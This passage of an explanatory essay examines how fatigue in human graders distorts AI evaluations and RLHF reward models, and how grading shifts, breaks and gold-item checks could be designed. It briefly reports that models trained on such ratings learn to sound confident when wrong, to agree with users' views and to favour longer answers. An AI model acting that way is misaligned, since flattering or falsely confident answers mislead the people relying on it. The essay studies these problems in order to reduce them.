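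Tired graders probably make more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps, the smaller reward model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when he swapped the 30% with the widest gaps. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports simulations in which no training method could undo errors on close calls. However, Wu's experiment exaggerates the harm from guessing, because he reversed every label among the close pairs, and a tired grader who guesses would still get about half of them right.

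Graders may not notice their own slips, either. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. On some trials, he showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They didn't object on 91% of those trials. Asking graders to justify a choice, as GDPval does, may therefore not reveal that they clicked on the wrong answer.

### Stricter grading in the afternoon

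A change in threshold can make two equally good models score differently. Suppose each model gives good answers half the time, and one grader scores the first in the morning and the second in the afternoon. "Yes" in the earlier example now means that the answer passes. The grader passes 84% of good answers and 16% of bad ones at the fresh setting, and 69% and 6.7% at the late setting.

morning: 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 16% = 50%

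afternoon: 0.5 × 69% + 0.5 × 6.7% ≈ 38%

The first model appears to be 12 percentage points better. More data will not remove this false gap but will make it look more convincing. With 100 answers from each model, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a cautious researcher might attribute the gap to chance. With 10,000 answers from each, it is 0.7 points, and the gap looks beyond doubt.

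The direction of fatigue's effect depends on what the grader needs evidence for. If the task is to flag faults, a stricter threshold leads graders to flag fewer, and the afternoon model passes 62% of the time instead of 38%. Without knowing how graders approach the task, a developer could not tell which model had benefited from fatigue.

Training is less vulnerable than testing to this kind of error. In the Bradley–Terry model, only the gap r_A − r_B matters, so subtracting the same amount from both scores changes nothing. A grader who compares two answers side by side judges both in the same state. Consistent with this, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that, for labels on a scale, shifting the whole scale hardly changed how well reward models ranked answers. Random labels did affect ranking, and accuracy fell from 80% when a quarter of the labels were random to 72% when three-quarters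 were.

The harm returns when grading time is linked to a feature of the answers. Suppose a developer has graders score an old model's answers in the morning and a new model's in the afternoon, then trains a reward model on all the scores. The reward model may learn to penalize whatever distinguishes the new answers, such as their layout, even though the graders didn't object to it.

Fatigue could also change which kind of answer graders prefer. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate the effect of such a change when graders share it. They focus mainly on distress, which they think may lead graders to favour comforting answers, but the calculation applies equally to fatigue. If 20% of comparisons come from graders in an altered state, and that state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer, the overall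 preference for such answers rises by 3 points, from 50% to 53%.

Hiring more graders under the same conditions does not reduce those 3 points. It also adds less information than hiring the same number of independent graders would. In one of their examples, 1,000 graders work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group, and provide only as much information as about 48 independent graders.

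### Relying on length and tone

A tired grader may also read less and choose the answer that looks better. A grader can notice length, neat formatting and a confident tone at a glance, but has to read carefully to catch a false statement in the fourth paragraph.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) did not test fatigue, but it used mouse tracking to follow people's reading as they compared two answers. Annotators reread an answer in about half of all comparisons, and they agreed with each other more when they did. If tired graders reread less, their judgments may become less reliable. But agreement was lower when reading took longer, presumably because difficult comparisons take more time, so time alone is a poor measure of care.

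A grader who always picked the longer summary without reading either one could agree with colleagues almost as often as a careful grader, so a simple check of agreement might not reveal the shortcut. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had a language model write five improved versions of each summary. Human judges preferred the longest version to a randomly chosen one 65% of the time. On a related task, two annotators who read the summaries agreed with each other 70% of the time. Longer summaries may really have been better because they covered more, and newer models may differ.

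A small number of such shortcuts can affect training more than the same number of random errors. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and graders choose by length alone in 5% of comparisons. The longer answer then wins 0.95 × 50% + 5%, or 52.5% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.10 higher. Random errors at the same rate would leave the two answers tied at 50%.

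Training can magnify that gap. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the result of ideal training under such a penalty:

odds of A over B after training = odds before × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.10 multiplies the probability of the longer answer, relative to the shorter one, by 2.7. Real training stops short of this ideal, and the reward model may also learn to give lower scores to answers that get too long. Even so, a bias too slight to notice in the labels might be obvious in the trained model.

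If graders don't check facts, they can also rate a confident false answer above a correct one that admits uncertainty, and the model learns to sound sure. It may also learn to agree with the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. According to 凤凰网, companies worried that chatbots trained on human ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough to be useful. None of this shows that fatigue was the cause, because confidence can sway a rested grader too.

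Even random errors in the labels may make a reward model give longer answers higher scores. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 after he swapped half of them. Labels that are half wrong contain no information about quality, but the model's scores still tended to rise with length. The Bradley–Terry calculation leaves out this effect because it assumes that the reward model learns only what the labels contain.

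### Which steps has anyone observed?

The effect of bad labels on training has the firmest support, because researchers can change labels and observe the result directly. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model judged to be wrong, which made up 25% of the conversation data and 20% of the summary data that Wang and colleagues later used. Models trained on the revised labels improved more than models trained on the originals, which suggests that ordinary grading errors already do some harm.

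These experiments used small models, and the researchers chose the errors themselves. Reversing labels does not show what tired graders do. In one of Wu's tests, the reward models only chose among answers that a language model had already written, and he did not retrain the language model on their scores. He judged the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels, which also contained errors.

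There is very little direct evidence on fatigue in people who grade AI output. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* reports that quality declined less over long sessions when annotators could express hesitation than when they simply chose an answer. Only five people used each method, so the difference may come from the people rather than the method. In the story-comparison study, the researchers checked for fatigue by tracking how long annotators took on each pair. They kept one very fast annotator's ratings partly because that person's pace was steady, but a steady pace doesn't show that the ratings stayed accurate. At 108 seconds a pair, an annotator would have to read more than 550 words a minute just to finish the stories, which would leave no time to rate six qualities.

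*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) simulated choosing annotators by their mood and fatigue as well as their past accuracy, and found that this reduced labelling errors. But the simulation assumed that fatigue lowers performance by 2% or 4%, so it cannot show that real annotators' performance drops by that much.

The rest is inference from other work. Raters of spoken English were more accurate on shorter shifts, and student annotators agreed less as a project went on. Mammogram readers and university graders became stricter, while financial analysts reissued more of their old forecasts. We can reasonably expect some of these effects among people who grade AI answers, but we can't assume a particular size or direction. For example, a stricter threshold matters less when choosing between two answers than when deciding whether to recall a woman after a mammogram.

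Outsiders can't easily check for fatigue, either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference data available for analysis often include the time of each judgment but don't reliably identify the grader. Records of breaks, workload and time on task are usually missing, so a researcher can't tell whether a label came from a grader's first comparison of the day or their six-hundredth.

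## How should long grading shifts be scheduled and checked?

Nobody has established how quickly graders of AI outputs tire, so developers must start with rules from other work and then measure their own graders. Some precautions are nearly free and make sense even if graders never tire, but expensive ones, such as shorter shifts, are worthwhile only if accuracy drops late in the day.

### Limits in other kinds of work

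US federal regulations (eCFR) limit how many microscope slides one person may examine for abnormal cells, as in cervical screening. The maximum is 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. Someone who examines slides for only four hours may do up to 50. At the maximum rate, each slide gets an average of 4.8 minutes.

The federal limit of 100 slides seems to rest more on judgment than on a measured threshold. The regulation gives no evidence for it, and a document of proposed revisions from New York State's Wadsworth Center (2026) has a limit of 80 gynaecological slides. ASCT (2012), a professional society, pointed out that the federal limit predates automated screening.

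The rest of the regulation is a better model for grading. A supervisor must set a limit for each screener, up to the maximum of 100, and reassess it at least every six months. To do this, the laboratory has a qualified colleague re-examine at least 10% of the cases the screener called negative. A supervisor also checks the gynaecological slides the screener called abnormal, so the laboratory can find misses and false alarms.

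The cap covers everything a person examines in 24 hours, across all laboratories. A similar rule would suit graders, because one company's limit doesn't cover the work a grader does for another.

Airports limit how long screeners review images at a stretch, rather than how many images they review. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least 10 minutes. The rule applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

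Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that this limit did not come from research on baggage images. An airport security expert told them it probably came from laboratory studies of vigilance. In their airport study, described earlier, screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes caught 85.5% of simulated threats, compared with 85.7% for those on the usual 20-minute schedule.

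The longer sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average, so the study is better evidence about half-hour sessions than hour-long ones. Detection did fall over a session when images came quickly, but only 15% of images came that fast. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. They also describe a study by Meuter and Lacherez in which screeners who saw more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of simulated threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

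Research on exam scoring offers more direct evidence on shift length. In the experiment by Ling and colleagues, raters of spoken English did best on a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions, although few raters worked each schedule. A warm-up with practice items, like the one GRE raters do, would suit graders who return after several days off.

### Breaks

Breaks can be expensive. If graders stopped for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of grading and had no other work to do during the breaks, a developer would need 50% more graders to finish the same work in the same hours. A ten-minute break after every 50 minutes would require 20% more.

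In simulated baggage screening, breaks have not improved performance. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) compared screeners who worked for 60 minutes without stopping with screeners who took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Performance did not decline in either group, though screeners with breaks felt less distress. Chavaillaz and colleagues tested novices and found no difference in performance between ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks and breaks that participants took when they liked. Both experiments covered about an hour of screening, so they provide little evidence about how breaks affect performance late in a long shift.

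Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan found that pupils in Denmark scored slightly lower on national tests taken later in the school day and slightly higher after a break. The tests had right answers, so the results concern accuracy and not just strictness. The effects were small compared with the differences between pupils, and a child taking an occasional test has little in common with a specialist comparing her three-hundredth pair of answers.

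The mammography results weigh against compulsory breaks, because a break partly reversed the fall in false alarms. Taylor Phillips and colleagues therefore want screening programmes to minimize interruptions and let experts choose when to stop. They acknowledge, however, laboratory evidence that both compulsory and self-chosen breaks can reduce the decline in vigilance over time.

Reducing false alarms is less valuable in grading than in cancer screening if it means missing more faults. Few of the women screened have cancer, but a large share of AI answers may contain a fault, so a stricter threshold for reporting faults could do much more harm in grading.

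A reasonable starting point is to let graders stop when they want, limit sessions to about two hours, and pay for short breaks. If breaks are unpaid, graders paid by the hour may lose money whenever they rest, and few will take the breaks they need.

### Order, pace and second graders

Random order takes almost no effort once the software supports it. If each grader receives answers from every model in random order, late grading affects all the models equally on average. This removes the false gap in pass rates described earlier, but it doesn't make a tired grader more accurate. Graders also shouldn't be able to put difficult items aside, or those items will pile up at the end of the shift.

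Having a second person work in the opposite order did not help English mammogram readers find more cancers, but it could make grading fairer. Suppose two graders each score 100 answers, and both become steadily stricter until their scores are 0.2 standard deviations lower than at the start. If they work in opposite orders, the tenth answer for one is the 91st for the other. Every answer's average score is then 0.1 standard deviations lower, so no answer gains from its position.

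The two graders' drifts cancel completely only if they are steady and equally large. Having graders work in opposite orders is worthwhile when two people already score every answer, but it doesn't justify hiring a second grader.

Quotas can force graders to rush late in a shift even if nobody is tired. Suppose a grader must compare 640 pairs in eight hours, or one every 45 seconds. If she takes 50 seconds per pair for the first six hours, she must average under 35 seconds on the remaining 208. The results from airports and the patent office suggest that this kind of pressure matters.

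A maximum avoids this pressure as long as nobody treats it as a target. American laboratories are not allowed to use the limit of 100 slides as a performance target, and grading companies could adopt the same rule.

### Help from AI

AI assistance might reduce the effort of grading by pointing out claims that need checking. Laboratories that examine cell samples have used similar assistance for years. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first image-assisted device in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day, and a later device had a limit of 170. Going from 100 slides to 200 in eight hours cuts the average time per slide from 4.8 minutes to 2.4. If developers raise graders' workload in the same way, they may cancel any relief the assistance provides.

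People can also rely too much on assistance. In a simulation with 112 professional airport screeners, software sometimes highlighted a harmless object while a real threat lay elsewhere in the bag. Screeners missed more knives when this happened. Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on automation when their workload is high, so busy graders may be the least likely to notice bad advice.

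Grading adds the risk that the assistant has weaknesses similar to those of the model under test and so overlooks the errors that the grader needs to find. Asking graders to record their own judgment before they see the assistant's advice would reduce this risk, but the assistant would then save them less time.

A developer can measure over-reliance on the assistant by including some test items that it gets wrong. If graders follow the wrong advice more often late in a shift, the assistance is hiding their fatigue instead of relieving it.

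### A monitoring design

Airports already use a system much like gold items (cases with a known correct answer). Threat image projection inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags and records whether the screener notices it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years. Screeners' results predicted how well they caught real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through.

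A developer could adapt the system to grading as follows.

1. Log the start and end of every judgment, break and shift. Record who made each judgment and in what order, because a date alone cannot show how long someone had been working.

2. Prepare gold items that look like ordinary work. In one study, screeners thought about a third of the projected threats looked unrealistic, and graders who spot a test may take extra care. Include sound answers as well as faulty ones, because the usual airport system records only hits and misses and cannot measure false alarms.

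3. Place the gold items at random positions. Each item should come early for some graders and late for others, or a few difficult items near the end could look like fatigue. Never give a grader the same item twice.

4. Hold back the results until the shift is over. Airports tell screeners at once whether they have found a fake threat, which may help them learn and stay motivated. In grading, immediate feedback would show people which items were tests and might briefly make them more alert.

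5. Compare each grader's late accuracy with the same grader's early accuracy, then average the differences. Comparing everyone who happens to be working late with everyone who is working early would mix up fatigue and skill.

6. Estimate the decision threshold and discrimination separately, using the hit rate on faulty gold items and the false-alarm rate on sound ones.

7. Let fresh and tired graders draw ordinary items from one pool at the same hour, as Andersson and colleagues did with nurses on overlapping shifts. Andersson and colleagues had to rely on existing schedules, but a developer could assign early and late starts at random and have each grader work both.

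Because fresh and tired graders draw from a shared pool, ordinary items can also be used to compare their standards. If fresh graders pass 50% of answers and tired graders pass 45%, their standards differ, even if nobody knows which answers deserved to pass. About 1,600 ordinary answers per group would be enough to detect that difference if every judgment were independent. Gold items are still needed to show which group is more accurate.

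A developer should also decide in advance what to do when a grader does poorly on the gold items. If a control test in an American clinical laboratory gives an unacceptable result, the laboratory must re-evaluate all patient results since the last acceptable test. Two or three gold items are too few to trigger a similar review, but if a grader's accuracy clearly drops over a whole afternoon, someone should recheck that afternoon's grades.

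### Measuring discrimination correctly

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally for cases with and without a target. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, describe recent evidence that another measure, dₐ, works better for such tasks:

dₐ = √[2 ÷ (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

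Here s is the spread of the evidence when there is no target, divided by its spread when there is one. If s is 1, dₐ equals d′. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger found that an s of about 0.6 suited baggage screening.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Suppose a fresh grader catches 84% of faults and raises false alarms on 16% of sound answers. Later the grader recognizes faults equally well but needs stronger evidence before reporting one, and false alarms fall to 6.7%. If s is 0.6, the hit rate falls to 76%. dₐ stays at 1.9, but d′ rises from 2.0 to 2.2, as though the grader had improved.

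The same problem could affect the Norwegian mammography results. If s were 0.6, the value used for baggage screening, the radiologists' discrimination would have fallen by about 6% between the 10th and 300th examinations, compared with 2% when measured by d′. Nobody has shown that this value suits mammograms or AI answers. Developers could estimate s for their own task by asking graders how confident they are about each gold item.

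### How many gold items?

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 85% in the first half of a shift to 80% in the second. The number of gold items needed in each half is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20] ÷ (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 900

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm when accuracy has not changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Detecting a fall of only 2 percentage points would require about 5,300 items in each half.

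One grader would take too long to complete 900 gold items in each half of the shift. If 5% of her 640 daily comparisons are gold items, she does 16 in each half and needs about 56 shifts. Her skill or the task may well have changed by then. Thirty graders could provide the same number in two days.

If each comparison takes five minutes, thirty graders would need about two and a half weeks. An expert might complete four comparisons a day on the professional tasks in GDPval, so a better check there would be to have a second expert regrade a random sample.

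The figure of 900 is also too low, because judgments by the same person are not independent. A skilled grader gets most of her gold items right, so her sixteenth item adds less information than the first item from somebody new. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of items per grader and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation that comes from differences between graders. In the field study by Buser and colleagues, differences between screeners and between their sessions accounted for 13% of the variation in detection. If a developer compared fresh graders with different people who were tired, and each did 16 gold items, this correlation would raise the requirement from 900 per group to about 2,700.

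Comparing each grader with herself removes most of this penalty, because her general skill affects both halves equally. But she may still have a good morning and a bad afternoon for reasons unrelated to fatigue. If such swings are as large as those between screeners' sessions, each half needs about 1,400 items. It's better to spread these items across many graders, because some people probably tire faster than others.

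Changes in the threshold are easier to detect than changes in discrimination. With 450 faulty and 450 sound gold items in each half, a developer could expect to detect a threshold change of 0.2, before any correction for repeated judgments. That is about the size of the shift among English mammogram readers over a long session. Discrimination would have to change by about 0.4, which is roughly what a grader who doesn't favour either answer loses when accuracy falls from 85% to 80%.

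These tests are a poor way to judge how tired one grader is. On a single shift with 16 gold items in each half, the difference between the grader's early and late accuracy has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

Comparing graders' overall accuracy takes fewer items. In the airport data, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, so 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. This held only when the tests were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 when results have consequences for a person, which would take about 170 tests by their formula.

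### Why speed alone is a poor alarm

The software already records speed, but faster work is a weak sign of falling accuracy because people also speed up with practice. Mammogram readers became much faster over a session without a measurable loss of sensitivity. The airport screeners studied by Buser and colleagues sped up at every workload, but their detection fell only when the workload was high. Among the Setswana annotators, most of the increase in speed came before agreement fell.

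Even a fairly good signal would produce many false alarms. Suppose accuracy drops in 20% of shifts, and graders speed up noticeably in 80% of those shifts but also in 60% of the others. Out of 100 shifts, an alarm triggered by speeding up would go off in 16 with a drop in accuracy and 48 without one, so three out of four alarms would be false.

Abdulmumin and colleagues also recommend watching for long runs of identical labels, but these runs are more frequent when one label is more common. If answers come in random order and half deserve to pass, about 6% of runs of passes will contain five or more answers. If 70% deserve to pass, 24% of runs will be that long.

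Both signals are better used to choose which graders to check. A grader needs checking if they finish in less time than it takes to read the answers, or if their runs of the same grade are much longer than expected from the gold items or other graders' labels. The check should compare their grades with known or independent answers.

### Which measures depend on the size of the effect?

| Measure | Main cost | Worth doing even if graders barely tire? |
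|---|---|---|
| Random order, with all models mixed together | Software changes | Yes |
| Records of judgments and breaks | Storage and some loss of privacy | Yes |
| Gold items | About 5% of grading time | Yes, they also reveal unclear criteria |
| Opposite orders for two graders | Almost none if both already score every item | Yes |
| Maximum workloads instead of quotas | Fewer grades on some days | Yes, haste can do harm without fatigue |
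| Paid breaks when graders want them | Some paid time | Probably, they may reduce distress |
| Compulsory breaks every 20 minutes | Up to a third of grading time | No |
| Shorter shifts | More people to hire and train | No |
| A second grader for late items | Twice the cost for those items | No |

Monitoring results can show whether shorter shifts are worth the money. Suppose graders are 85% accurate for the first four hours and 80% accurate for the next four. Their error rate averages 17.5% over the full shift, but would be 15% if the shift ended after four hours. By the earlier formula for random errors, training would then need 14% fewer labels, so the shorter shift saves money if it raises the cost per label by less than about 16%. If accuracy falls by only one point in the second four hours, that limit drops to about 3%.

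New graders may be less accurate than experienced ones, which could cancel the gain from shorter shifts. Shorter shifts also help little if each person must still grade the same number of items, as the trials of doctors' working hours suggest. If tired graders consistently favour long or confident answers, collecting more labels won't remove that bias, so even a small decline in accuracy might justify ending the shift earlier.
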